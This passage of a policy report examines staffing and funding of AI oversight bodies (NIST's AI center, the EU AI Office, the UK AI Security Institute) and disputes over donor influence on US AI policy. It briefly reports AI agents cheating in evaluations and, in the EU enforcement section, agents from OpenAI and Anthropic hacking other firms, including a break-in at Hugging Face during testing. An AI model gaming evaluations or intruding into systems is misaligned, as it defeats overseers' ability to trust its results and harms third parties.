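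The center still tests models for dangerous abilities. Under the remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates national security risks, mainly from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The remit does not list loss of human control as a risk, although the center has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. The center also looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models and represents the United States against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. A count of its staff would therefore include some people who don't work on catastrophic risk.

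There is no public count of the staff at NIST's AI center. NIST says on its careers page only that teams are small and work in Washington and San Francisco. The center gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. At GAO's average cost of about $221,000 per full-time equivalent, that would pay for a rough maximum of 45 people if the center spent nothing on computing, travel or contractors. It could have more if universities or other agencies lent it staff at their own expense. Britain's AI Security Institute, with about eight times the budget, has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

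In March 2026 the center was inviting AI experts to apply as its work expanded (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*), but it has had trouble keeping leaders. In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Other staff have left too. The center also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

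In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics worry that political appointees could suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more influence and money. The moves could also leave the small center short of experienced managers.

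In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill from Representative Obernolte that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* supports such a law because it would make the center harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and the added stability might attract better staff.

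A law would not guarantee the center enough money. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls its current funding precarious, and the Institute for Progress thinks the center needs more resources for the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan has given it. The Office of Technology Assessment has had no staff since 1995, although the Intergovernmental Personnel Act still lists it among the agencies that may borrow staff.

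## Staffing the EU AI Office

The European AI Office has a statutory basis, so it is harder to dismantle than the American testing center. Its main difficulty has been hiring. It went 18 months without a head of AI safety and about two years without a lead scientific adviser.

### Units and legal tasks

The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, so it hires under the same rules as the rest of the Commission. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs.

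Two of the units do most of the enforcement. The Regulation and Compliance unit (A.2) helps investigate companies and penalize breaches. The AI safety unit (A.3) looks for systemic risks in the most capable models, studies ways to reduce them and works out how to test for them, as Eunews (2024) reported before the Office opened.

The other four units mainly promote AI. One funds research on AI and robotics, another works with other countries on uses such as weather modeling and cancer diagnosis, and a third encourages businesses to adopt the technology, according to EUbusiness. The Commission added the fourth, for health and life sciences, within a year of the Office's launch. A headcount for the whole Office therefore includes people who fund robotics projects and do not regulate AI companies.

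According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Office has well over 100 responsibilities. These include writing guidelines for companies, drawing up codes of practice with developers and outside experts, classifying models that carry systemic risk, and helping national authorities apply the Act consistently.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not punish companies for breaking them during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability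 in the EU, the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, said in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

The Office also became responsible for some AI systems, the products that companies build on the models. It enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain harmful uses when one company supplies both the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities deal with most other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The figures below exclude their staff.

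Amendments that took effect in July 2026 expanded the Office's enforcement role but delayed the rules for many high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, which gives the Office more time to hire.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Constantin (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI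 Act Newsletter #115*).

These cases need lawyers as well as engineers. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test. The New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Office may therefore have to defend its jurisdiction before its engineers can check OpenAI's account of the incident.

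### Headcount since 2024

The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it presented the Office in May 2024. *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) reported that they would be in place when the Office began work on 16 June, but hiring was much slower. In December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put the total at around 85, with only about 30 working on the AI Act (Voss, 2024, in *Getting serious about AI rules*).

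| Date | Whole office | Enforcement units | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 people working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Not given | data.europa.eu |
| Fall 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | More than 40 in AI safety | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | Not given | 36 in AI safety | Stan |
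| July 2026 | Not given | 71 in AI safety and compliance together | Politis |
| September 2026 | Not given | About 40 in AI safety | New York Times, via Uuk |

The mid-2025 figure comes from *The European AI Office*, an article on the official EU site data.europa.eu. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the figure of more than 140 when Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

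Virkkunen's figure for the AI safety unit is slightly higher than the 36 that *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July. A few people may have left between the two counts, or Virkkunen may have included trainees or officials on loan from national governments. "About 40" is a reasonable figure for the second half of 2026.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), a Cypriot news report, gives a combined figure of 71 for the compliance and safety units, which is also consistent with the other figures. The compliance unit would have 35 people if the safety unit had 36, and about 30 if the safety unit had just over 40. The Office's other 70 or so people work in the other four units or in its management.

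If the 30 people Voss counted were in the same two units, the enforcement staff more than doubled in about 19 months, while the whole Office grew by about two-thirds. But the count of people "working on the AI Act" may not cover the same staff as those units, so the comparison is rough.

The Office also fell behind its hiring plans in 2025. It told Transformer that it meant to add 35 people to its staff of 125 by the end of that year, bringing the total to about 160. Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" suggests that it hired fewer people or that departures offset some of the hiring. The Commission's web page is not a reliable guide to recent growth, because it still gives the figure of more than 125 even though it mentions a political agreement reached in May 2026.

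Not all of the Office's staff are additions to the workforce since 2022. Sioli already ran the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry, and Kilian Gross, the first head of the compliance unit, had led AI policy development at DG CONNECT, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Voss recalls that in December 2023 the Commission promised 80 additional staff for the AI Act. If the planned 140 included those 80, about 60 were existing Commission staff.

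### The 38 to 40 further posts

On 31 July 2026, the Associated Press reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office who would begin monitoring AI companies (ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)). The Commission was still looking for applicants at the time, although the report reads as if the new team was ready to start.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the official call for these contract staff, sets an application deadline of 8 September 2026. It estimates about 40 openings during 2027, so these posts do not belong in the 2026 headcount.

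The recruitment also depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028–2034. The Commission reserved the right to change, postpone or stop the recruitment depending on the outcome.

MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to add 53 staff to centralize enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test new AI systems. The 53 may include the 38 or 40 posts, so adding the figures together could count the same jobs twice.

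### Applying for a contract post

The 2026 call covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals for the AI safety and compliance units. The technology specialists would test models, help investigate companies and watch for new risks. The Commission wants people who know about subjects such as model evaluations, the security of model weights, AI chips, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It also invites social scientists who can run experiments and surveys on AI's effects.

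Legal officers need a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. The experience must include hands-on work on compliance or investigations, in fields such as EU digital law, competition or product safety, so academic papers on the AI Act alone would not be enough.

Every applicant must be an EU citizen, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory command of a second. They must register with the EU's personnel selection office and then fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a post opens, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches. It may invite those applicants to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Applicants must pass the test before the Commission can hire them, but passing does not guarantee an offer.

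Successful applicants get a one-year contract in Brussels, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. They then have to leave unless they find another kind of post at the Commission. The Office could lose a model evaluator just as that person becomes one of its most experienced, though six years is much longer than the one or two years most American fellows serve.

### Pay, delays and nationality

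Recent job notices offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, Transformer reported in 2025, and EU staff pay little tax. These are good salaries by the standards of most European employers, including universities, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The top of the EU range is a little below the $130,000 that Horizon now pays its middle grade, though the lower tax may make up the difference.

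András Baneth, a consultant who studies EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's fixed pay scales leave little room to offer a sought-after engineer more. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, said that hiring takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The institute helps fund Transformer's publisher, but the long vacancies described below support Uuk's complaint.

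The citizenship rule excludes many researchers who already live nearby, including British ones in London. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank interface, points out that there are few European AI experts. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer AI hubs such as London and Paris to Brussels.

The Commission also faces pressure to hire from all 27 member states. Baneth doubts that any written rule requires a particular distribution of nationalities and thinks it is more of an unspoken political wish. The pressure could still slow hiring when the strongest applicants come from a few countries.

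The Office has still recruited some well-qualified people. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first staff member, came from Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. At least two people moved from the Office to the British institute in 2025.

### Two years to fill the leading technical posts

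By mid-June 2024 the Commission had named the Office's director and the heads of four of its five original units. The only senior posts still vacant were head of AI safety and lead scientific adviser, and both needed someone engineers would respect.

Petropoulos and Reddel criticized the delay after the Office had gone more than 100 days without filling either post. They noted that within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety in a similar time.

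The Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to lead the AI safety unit in December 2025, 18 months after the launch (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has worked in digital policy for two decades. This experience suits managing a unit inside the Commission, but Petropoulos and Reddel had a different kind of background in mind when they praised Christiano's appointment.

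Applications for the scientific adviser's post closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce its choice until the end of July 2026. It chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on ways to verify and control AI systems. Abate has a doctorate from Berkeley and has taught at Delft, according to the fuller version of the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The adviser's duties include supporting the Office's work on testing models.

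Both posts were therefore vacant in the summer of 2025, when the Office completed the code of practice for general-purpose models and the rules for those models took effect. The new adviser started just as the Office gained its enforcement powers.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain opened its AI institute in 2023, a year before the AI Office opened. The institute had more than 150 staff by December 2024, according to Voss, and about 250 in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. A 2026 newspaper report gave a figure of roughly 100 employees. That is close to the 2025 count of technical staff, so it probably includes only them and is not good evidence that the institute has shrunk.

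The AI Office's safety unit is a closer match for the British institute than the whole office is. Comparing the institute's 250 staff with the office's 140 would be misleading, because the institute has no units that fund robotics or promote AI in health care. If most of the safety unit's roughly 40 people have technical backgrounds, as Virkkunen told Müller, it has between 20 and 40 technical staff, against about 90 at the institute.

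The institute began with £100 million (about $135 million), while the Centre for Future Generations put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million (about $55 million), though the two sums may not cover the same number of years. Britain also lets the institute pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

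The British institute has no law to enforce, so it depends on companies to give it access to their models and cannot fine one that refuses. The AI Office can now insist on access, but it must follow legal procedures and be ready to defend its decisions in court, so it needs more lawyers and case managers per engineer than the institute does. Even with the same number of staff, it would probably do less technical research.

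Britain probably hired so much faster because of its higher pay, more open nationality rules and simpler procedures. The difference in legal powers doesn't explain the gap. The Commission could shorten its own procedures fairly easily, but the pay scales and the citizenship rule are part of the staff regulations for all EU institutions, which only new legislation can change.

### How many people the Office needs

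In December 2024, Voss asked for more than 200 staff in the AI safety and compliance units by the end of 2025. Virkkunen had promised to bring the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to 200 by the same date, and Voss thought AI should get at least as many. The two units had 71 people in July 2026. If the Commission fills all 40 contract posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, they will have 111, a little over half the number Voss wanted in place by the end of 2025.

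In September 2026, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech website, reported that eight think tanks, which it does not name, and dozens of experts had signed an open letter asking the Commission for 160 staff by 2030. It describes the 36 people in the AI safety unit as the whole enforcement team for Europe, which leaves out the compliance unit. It is therefore unclear whether the signatories want 160 people in the safety unit alone, which would more than quadruple it, or across both units, which would be less than Voss asked for. Their target is separate from the 160 staff that the whole Office had hoped to reach by the end of 2025.

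The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. It had already advertised the contract posts in July. In her earlier reply to Müller, Virkkunen did not accept that the Office lacked capacity. She stressed the technical backgrounds of the staff and the help that DG CONNECT gets from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Criticism continued after enforcement began. Voss said on a podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI, according to Uuk's October newsletter. The New York Times article that gave the figure of about 40 people for the safety unit also found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement. In November, The Future Society and two other groups, supported by two members of the Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders for full enforcement (Uuk). They want the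 Office to be able to check the computing power and test results that companies report, because the strictest rules rely largely on the companies' own declarations.

AI Founders expects the Office to act mainly on complaints while it has so few staff. That may be true of ordinary AI systems, which number in the thousands, but far fewer companies make general-purpose models. By mid-September 2025, 27 had signed the code of practice, so a safety unit of 40 would have one or two people for each company, and more for those whose models carry systemic risk. This may be enough to read a company's safety reports and ask good questions, but the Office would probably need a larger team or outside help to repeat the company's tests on several new models a year.

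### The scientific panel and outside contractors

A scientific panel of 60 independent AI experts advises the Office and the national authorities. It first met shortly before enforcement began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

The panel gives the Office access to specialists it could not hire, including people who want to keep their university posts. Under the AI Act, the panel can also send the Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, and the Office can respond by evaluating the model. Outside scientists can therefore raise dangers that the Office's staff have missed.

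The panel's 60 experts advise the Office part-time and are not on its staff. The Commission decides whether to open a case, demand access to a model or fine a company. If each expert worked one day a month, a hypothetical figure, the panel would provide about three full-time equivalents. Adding all 60 to the Office's 140 staff would give a headcount of 200 and greatly overstate the available labor.

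The Office also prepared a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Some of the contractors' employees will do much the same work as the AI safety unit and will be part of the AI policy workforce during that time, but the Office's staff figures don't include them.

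## Who pays for AI policy staff, and the dispute over influence

Public budgets pay for congressional aides, GAO analysts and the staff of the EU AI Office. Private donors pay for many of the fellows and specialist institutes, and much of that money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Since 2023, critics have argued that Open Philanthropy's grants give people who worry about catastrophic risk too much say over American AI policy.

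### Grants from Moskovitz and Tuna

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the people who became Horizon's first fellows, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) puts this seed funding at $2.9 million and adds that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. At Horizon's 2027 pay rates, $11.8 million would pay about two classes of 35 fellows for a year, excluding the cost of running the program.

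The table also draws on Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* and Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which summarizes tax filings.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $55 million | Politico |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $42 million | Politico |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Horizon's first fellows | $2.9 million | Washington Examiner |
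| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Rethink Priorities, for AI governance | $2.7 million | Semafor |
| Late 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Politico |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND, for AI risks | $5.5 million | Politico |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | Politico |
| 2023 | Good Ventures | Horizon | $11.8 million | Washington Examiner |
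| 2024 | National Philanthropic Trust | Horizon | $7.5 million | Grantable |
| 2024 | Vanguard Charitable | Horizon | $3.4 million | Grantable |

The last two donors manage donor-advised funds. Someone gives money to such a fund, takes the tax deduction and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The filings name the fund but not the person, so the public cannot tell who gave the $10.9 million that Horizon received from these two donors in 2024. The filing for the $7.5 million grant lists its purpose only as "health".

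Horizon has also made grants of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's database entry *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*. When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed to TechCongress and AAAS as other groups that fund congressional fellows. Those programs have other donors and their own selection rules, but Horizon's grants mean they are not completely separate from it.

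### Other private donors and public money

Some groups started without Open Philanthropy funding. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Semafor in 2023 that he was funding the group entirely himself. Other groups don't say who funds them. The Secure AI Project, which promotes state AI safety bills, does not disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. The group replied that it works with legislators of both parties and that the public overwhelmingly supports its aims.

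Technology companies and their founders have also paid for government staff, as with the AAAS class of 2023. Politico reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had funded the placement of associates in the White House science office. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas cited that report in July 2024, when he asked four agencies which of their AI staff had outside funding. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* notes that agencies don't have to tell the Office of Personnel Management about staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Without that information, nobody can count how many executive branch staff donors have paid for.

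Public money also reaches think tanks. RAND gets more than half its funding from the federal government, according to the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a hostile article about AI safety groups. Cruz has also investigated whether the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, used federal grants to promote state AI laws (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*).

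### The charge about congressional fellows

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring licenses for companies that develop advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

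The critics saw two conflicts of interest. The first is ideological, because Open Philanthropy wants Congress to act on catastrophic risk and pays for fellows who can help write the bills. The second is financial. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, so rules that protected those companies from competitors might benefit people connected to the donor. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress to write the rules.

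The evidence for a financial conflict is weaker. Open Philanthropy's money for OpenAI was a grant, so it received no shares. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity. The charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. The ideological conflict would exist even if Moskovitz had never owned shares in the company.

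Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that the program valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later fellowship page left out the sentence about catastrophic risks, and Horizon says it doesn't screen for such beliefs. The 2022 document suggests that the first class may have leaned toward the donor's concerns, but it isn't good evidence about the classes of 2025 or 2026.

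Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, and photographs showed at least two of them at one of Schumer's closed forums. Politico did not trace any specific bill provision to a fellow. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Young's spokesperson said the office's fellow did little AI work.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

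RAND's influence on policy is better documented. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen it. RAND confirmed to Politico that Alstott had sent the email and said he had asked recipients to keep the plan private because it was unfinished.

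In December 2023, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI. They were especially involved in Section 4, which required companies developing powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. This account comes from Cruz's September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny said at an internal meeting shortly before Biden signed the order that RAND's analyses informed "a key executive action" expected the following week.

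RAND's spokesman said it had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. He also said that RAND exists to share research and expertise with policymakers (DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023)). An AI researcher who spoke to Politico disagreed, arguing that helping an administration write up its own priorities is technical assistance, but being the first to recommend key provisions is an "influence operation" (quoted by Liberty Nation, a conservative website).

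Cruz also says in his letter that the order contains all six recommendations Alstott made to a Senate panel in September 2023. The match is consistent with RAND having shaped the order. But Alstott testified about six weeks before Biden signed it, when officials had probably settled much of the text, so he may have recommended measures the White House already intended to take.

It is also unclear how much the donor mattered. Matheny and Alstott had held senior technology jobs in the White House before Open Philanthropy gave RAND its first AI grant in April 2023, and they would have had contacts there without the money. RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings, but some employees worried that the grants had turned the organization into a vehicle for effective altruism, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), an interview with the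 reporter who broke the story.

Ben Buchanan, who helped design Biden's controls on chip exports, was on loan to the White House from Georgetown, where Open Philanthropy funded almost all of CSET's work. But the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary and benefits every month, according to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

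### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

The Washington Examiner's main example from Congress is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican whose office hosted a Horizon fellow. During that time, his office wrote letters with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final text that December.

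| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures funded Horizon | Documented |
| Banks's office hosted a Horizon fellow | Documented |
| The office worked on Nvidia and China during the fellowship | Documented |
| The fellow helped write the GAIN AI Act | Inferred; the office did not answer when asked |
| Banks would not have introduced the bill without the fellow | Inferred, with no direct evidence |
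| The fellow acted on the donors' wishes | Inferred, with no direct evidence |

The fellow may well have worked on the bill, since offices take fellows for this kind of task. The most important question is whether Banks would have acted differently without a fellow, which seems doubtful. He had pushed for a harder line on China for years in the House, and many national security conservatives support chip controls without worrying about catastrophic risk. Drafts or emails in which the fellow proposed the idea would be better evidence of influence.

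The newspaper found two other fellows who worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls. Both received offers to stay in government. Horizon openly published their profiles, including this work. The cases show that fellows work on subjects their donors care about, but not what the committee or the bureau would have done with a different fellow.

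### How Horizon answers

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't send fellows to particular offices and leaves their work entirely to the host. Several hosts supported this account. Heinrich's office told Politico that its fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee said its fellow worked on the committee's own priorities.

By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This is good evidence that Horizon does not favor one party. It is weaker evidence on whether the placements serve donors' concerns about catastrophic risk, because a donor who wanted Congress to act on that risk would need votes from both parties and so would have good reason to place fellows with each.

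The fellows also disagree with one another. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubt effective altruism and export controls. This is thin evidence, since the source knew the fellows socially, but some fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and against burdensome rules. Nobody has surveyed a whole class, so it is unclear how many fellows are skeptics.

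These replies don't rule out that donors can influence policy without giving orders, by choosing which programs to fund and which subjects they cover. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, which can give wealthy donors' preferences more presence in policy debates. The same is true of donors to conservative think tanks and civil rights groups. Disclosure would help readers and legislators judge such influence, and David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the House's independent ethics office, asked for it in 2023. Horizon lists its fellows publicly, but it did not tell Politico what share of its money came from Open Philanthropy.

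Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, would prefer that government offices had enough permanent experts to make the fellowships unnecessary. Both critics and supporters of the program told Politico that it had grown because Congress had so few permanent experts.

### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

Another objection concerns priorities, and would apply even if every fellow were independent. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in Politico's article that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might make only one serious attempt to address AI before moving on. If so, time spent on hypothetical bioweapons would leave less time to help people whom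 algorithms have already wrongly refused loans.

The objection also applies to think tanks. The Politico reporter told Schreckinger that skeptical researchers hesitated to publicly criticize the focus on extinction because Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field. Some suspected that technology funders favored distant risks because rules on privacy or copyright would cost companies more in the short term. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would mainly affect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones.

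RAND replied that analysts can study both kinds of risk at once. That is true of analysts, but it doesn't settle the question for Congress, which has less time. The best answer is that events since 2023 don't fit the idea of a single chance. Congress passed the Take It Down Act against non-consensual sexual deepfakes in 2025 but has not enacted licensing for advanced AI. State legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills, many about present harms.

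Research on public opinion supports the same conclusion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments did not cover congressional aides, who have limited working hours and may have to take time from one issue to work on another.

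The two camps have also begun to cooperate. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups, labor unions and a conservative think tank had endorsed a common set of priorities, including keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The new allies don't necessarily share the safety groups' most extreme fears. But rules on testing, liability and disclosure can serve both causes, so working on one doesn't always take time from the other.

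### Industry lobbyists and campaign money

Company lobbyists fall outside the AI policy workforce as defined here, but they compete with it for legislators' attention. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The estimate of 357 given earlier came from a rounded ratio based on this count. The same companies had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026).

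Alphabet alone had 111 lobbyists and Meta 86. TechCongress and Horizon together have perhaps 27 fellows in Congress, by the rough estimate given earlier. That is about 12 lobbyists per fellow, though neither group works only on AI. Fellows have an advantage over most lobbyists because they work inside a congressional office and help write its memos.

The money is similarly unequal. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025 (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*), more than twice what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. AI lobbying by all companies and groups reached a record $130 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). In the first half of 2026, 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying, about 10% more than a year earlier. These sums exclude the companies'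 donations to think tanks and fellowships, and Horizon's income excludes what its donors give to advocacy groups.

AI companies lobby for different positions. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, partly on export controls and AI safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)). Many donors worried about catastrophic risk would agree with it on both subjects. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has opposed tighter export controls.

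AI companies and their staff also fund election campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties, Digital Journal reported.

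Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and five other employees together gave over $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. In a race for a House seat in Manhattan, committees on each side spent millions for and against Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety laws, who lost. Public First Action then announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Most of this money is spent on persuading voters, so it adds few policy staff, but it influences who is elected to Congress and hires them.

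### The Trump administration's attacks in 2026

White House officials had criticized effective altruism before 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser, attacked what he called an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused it of using California to impose rules on the whole country.

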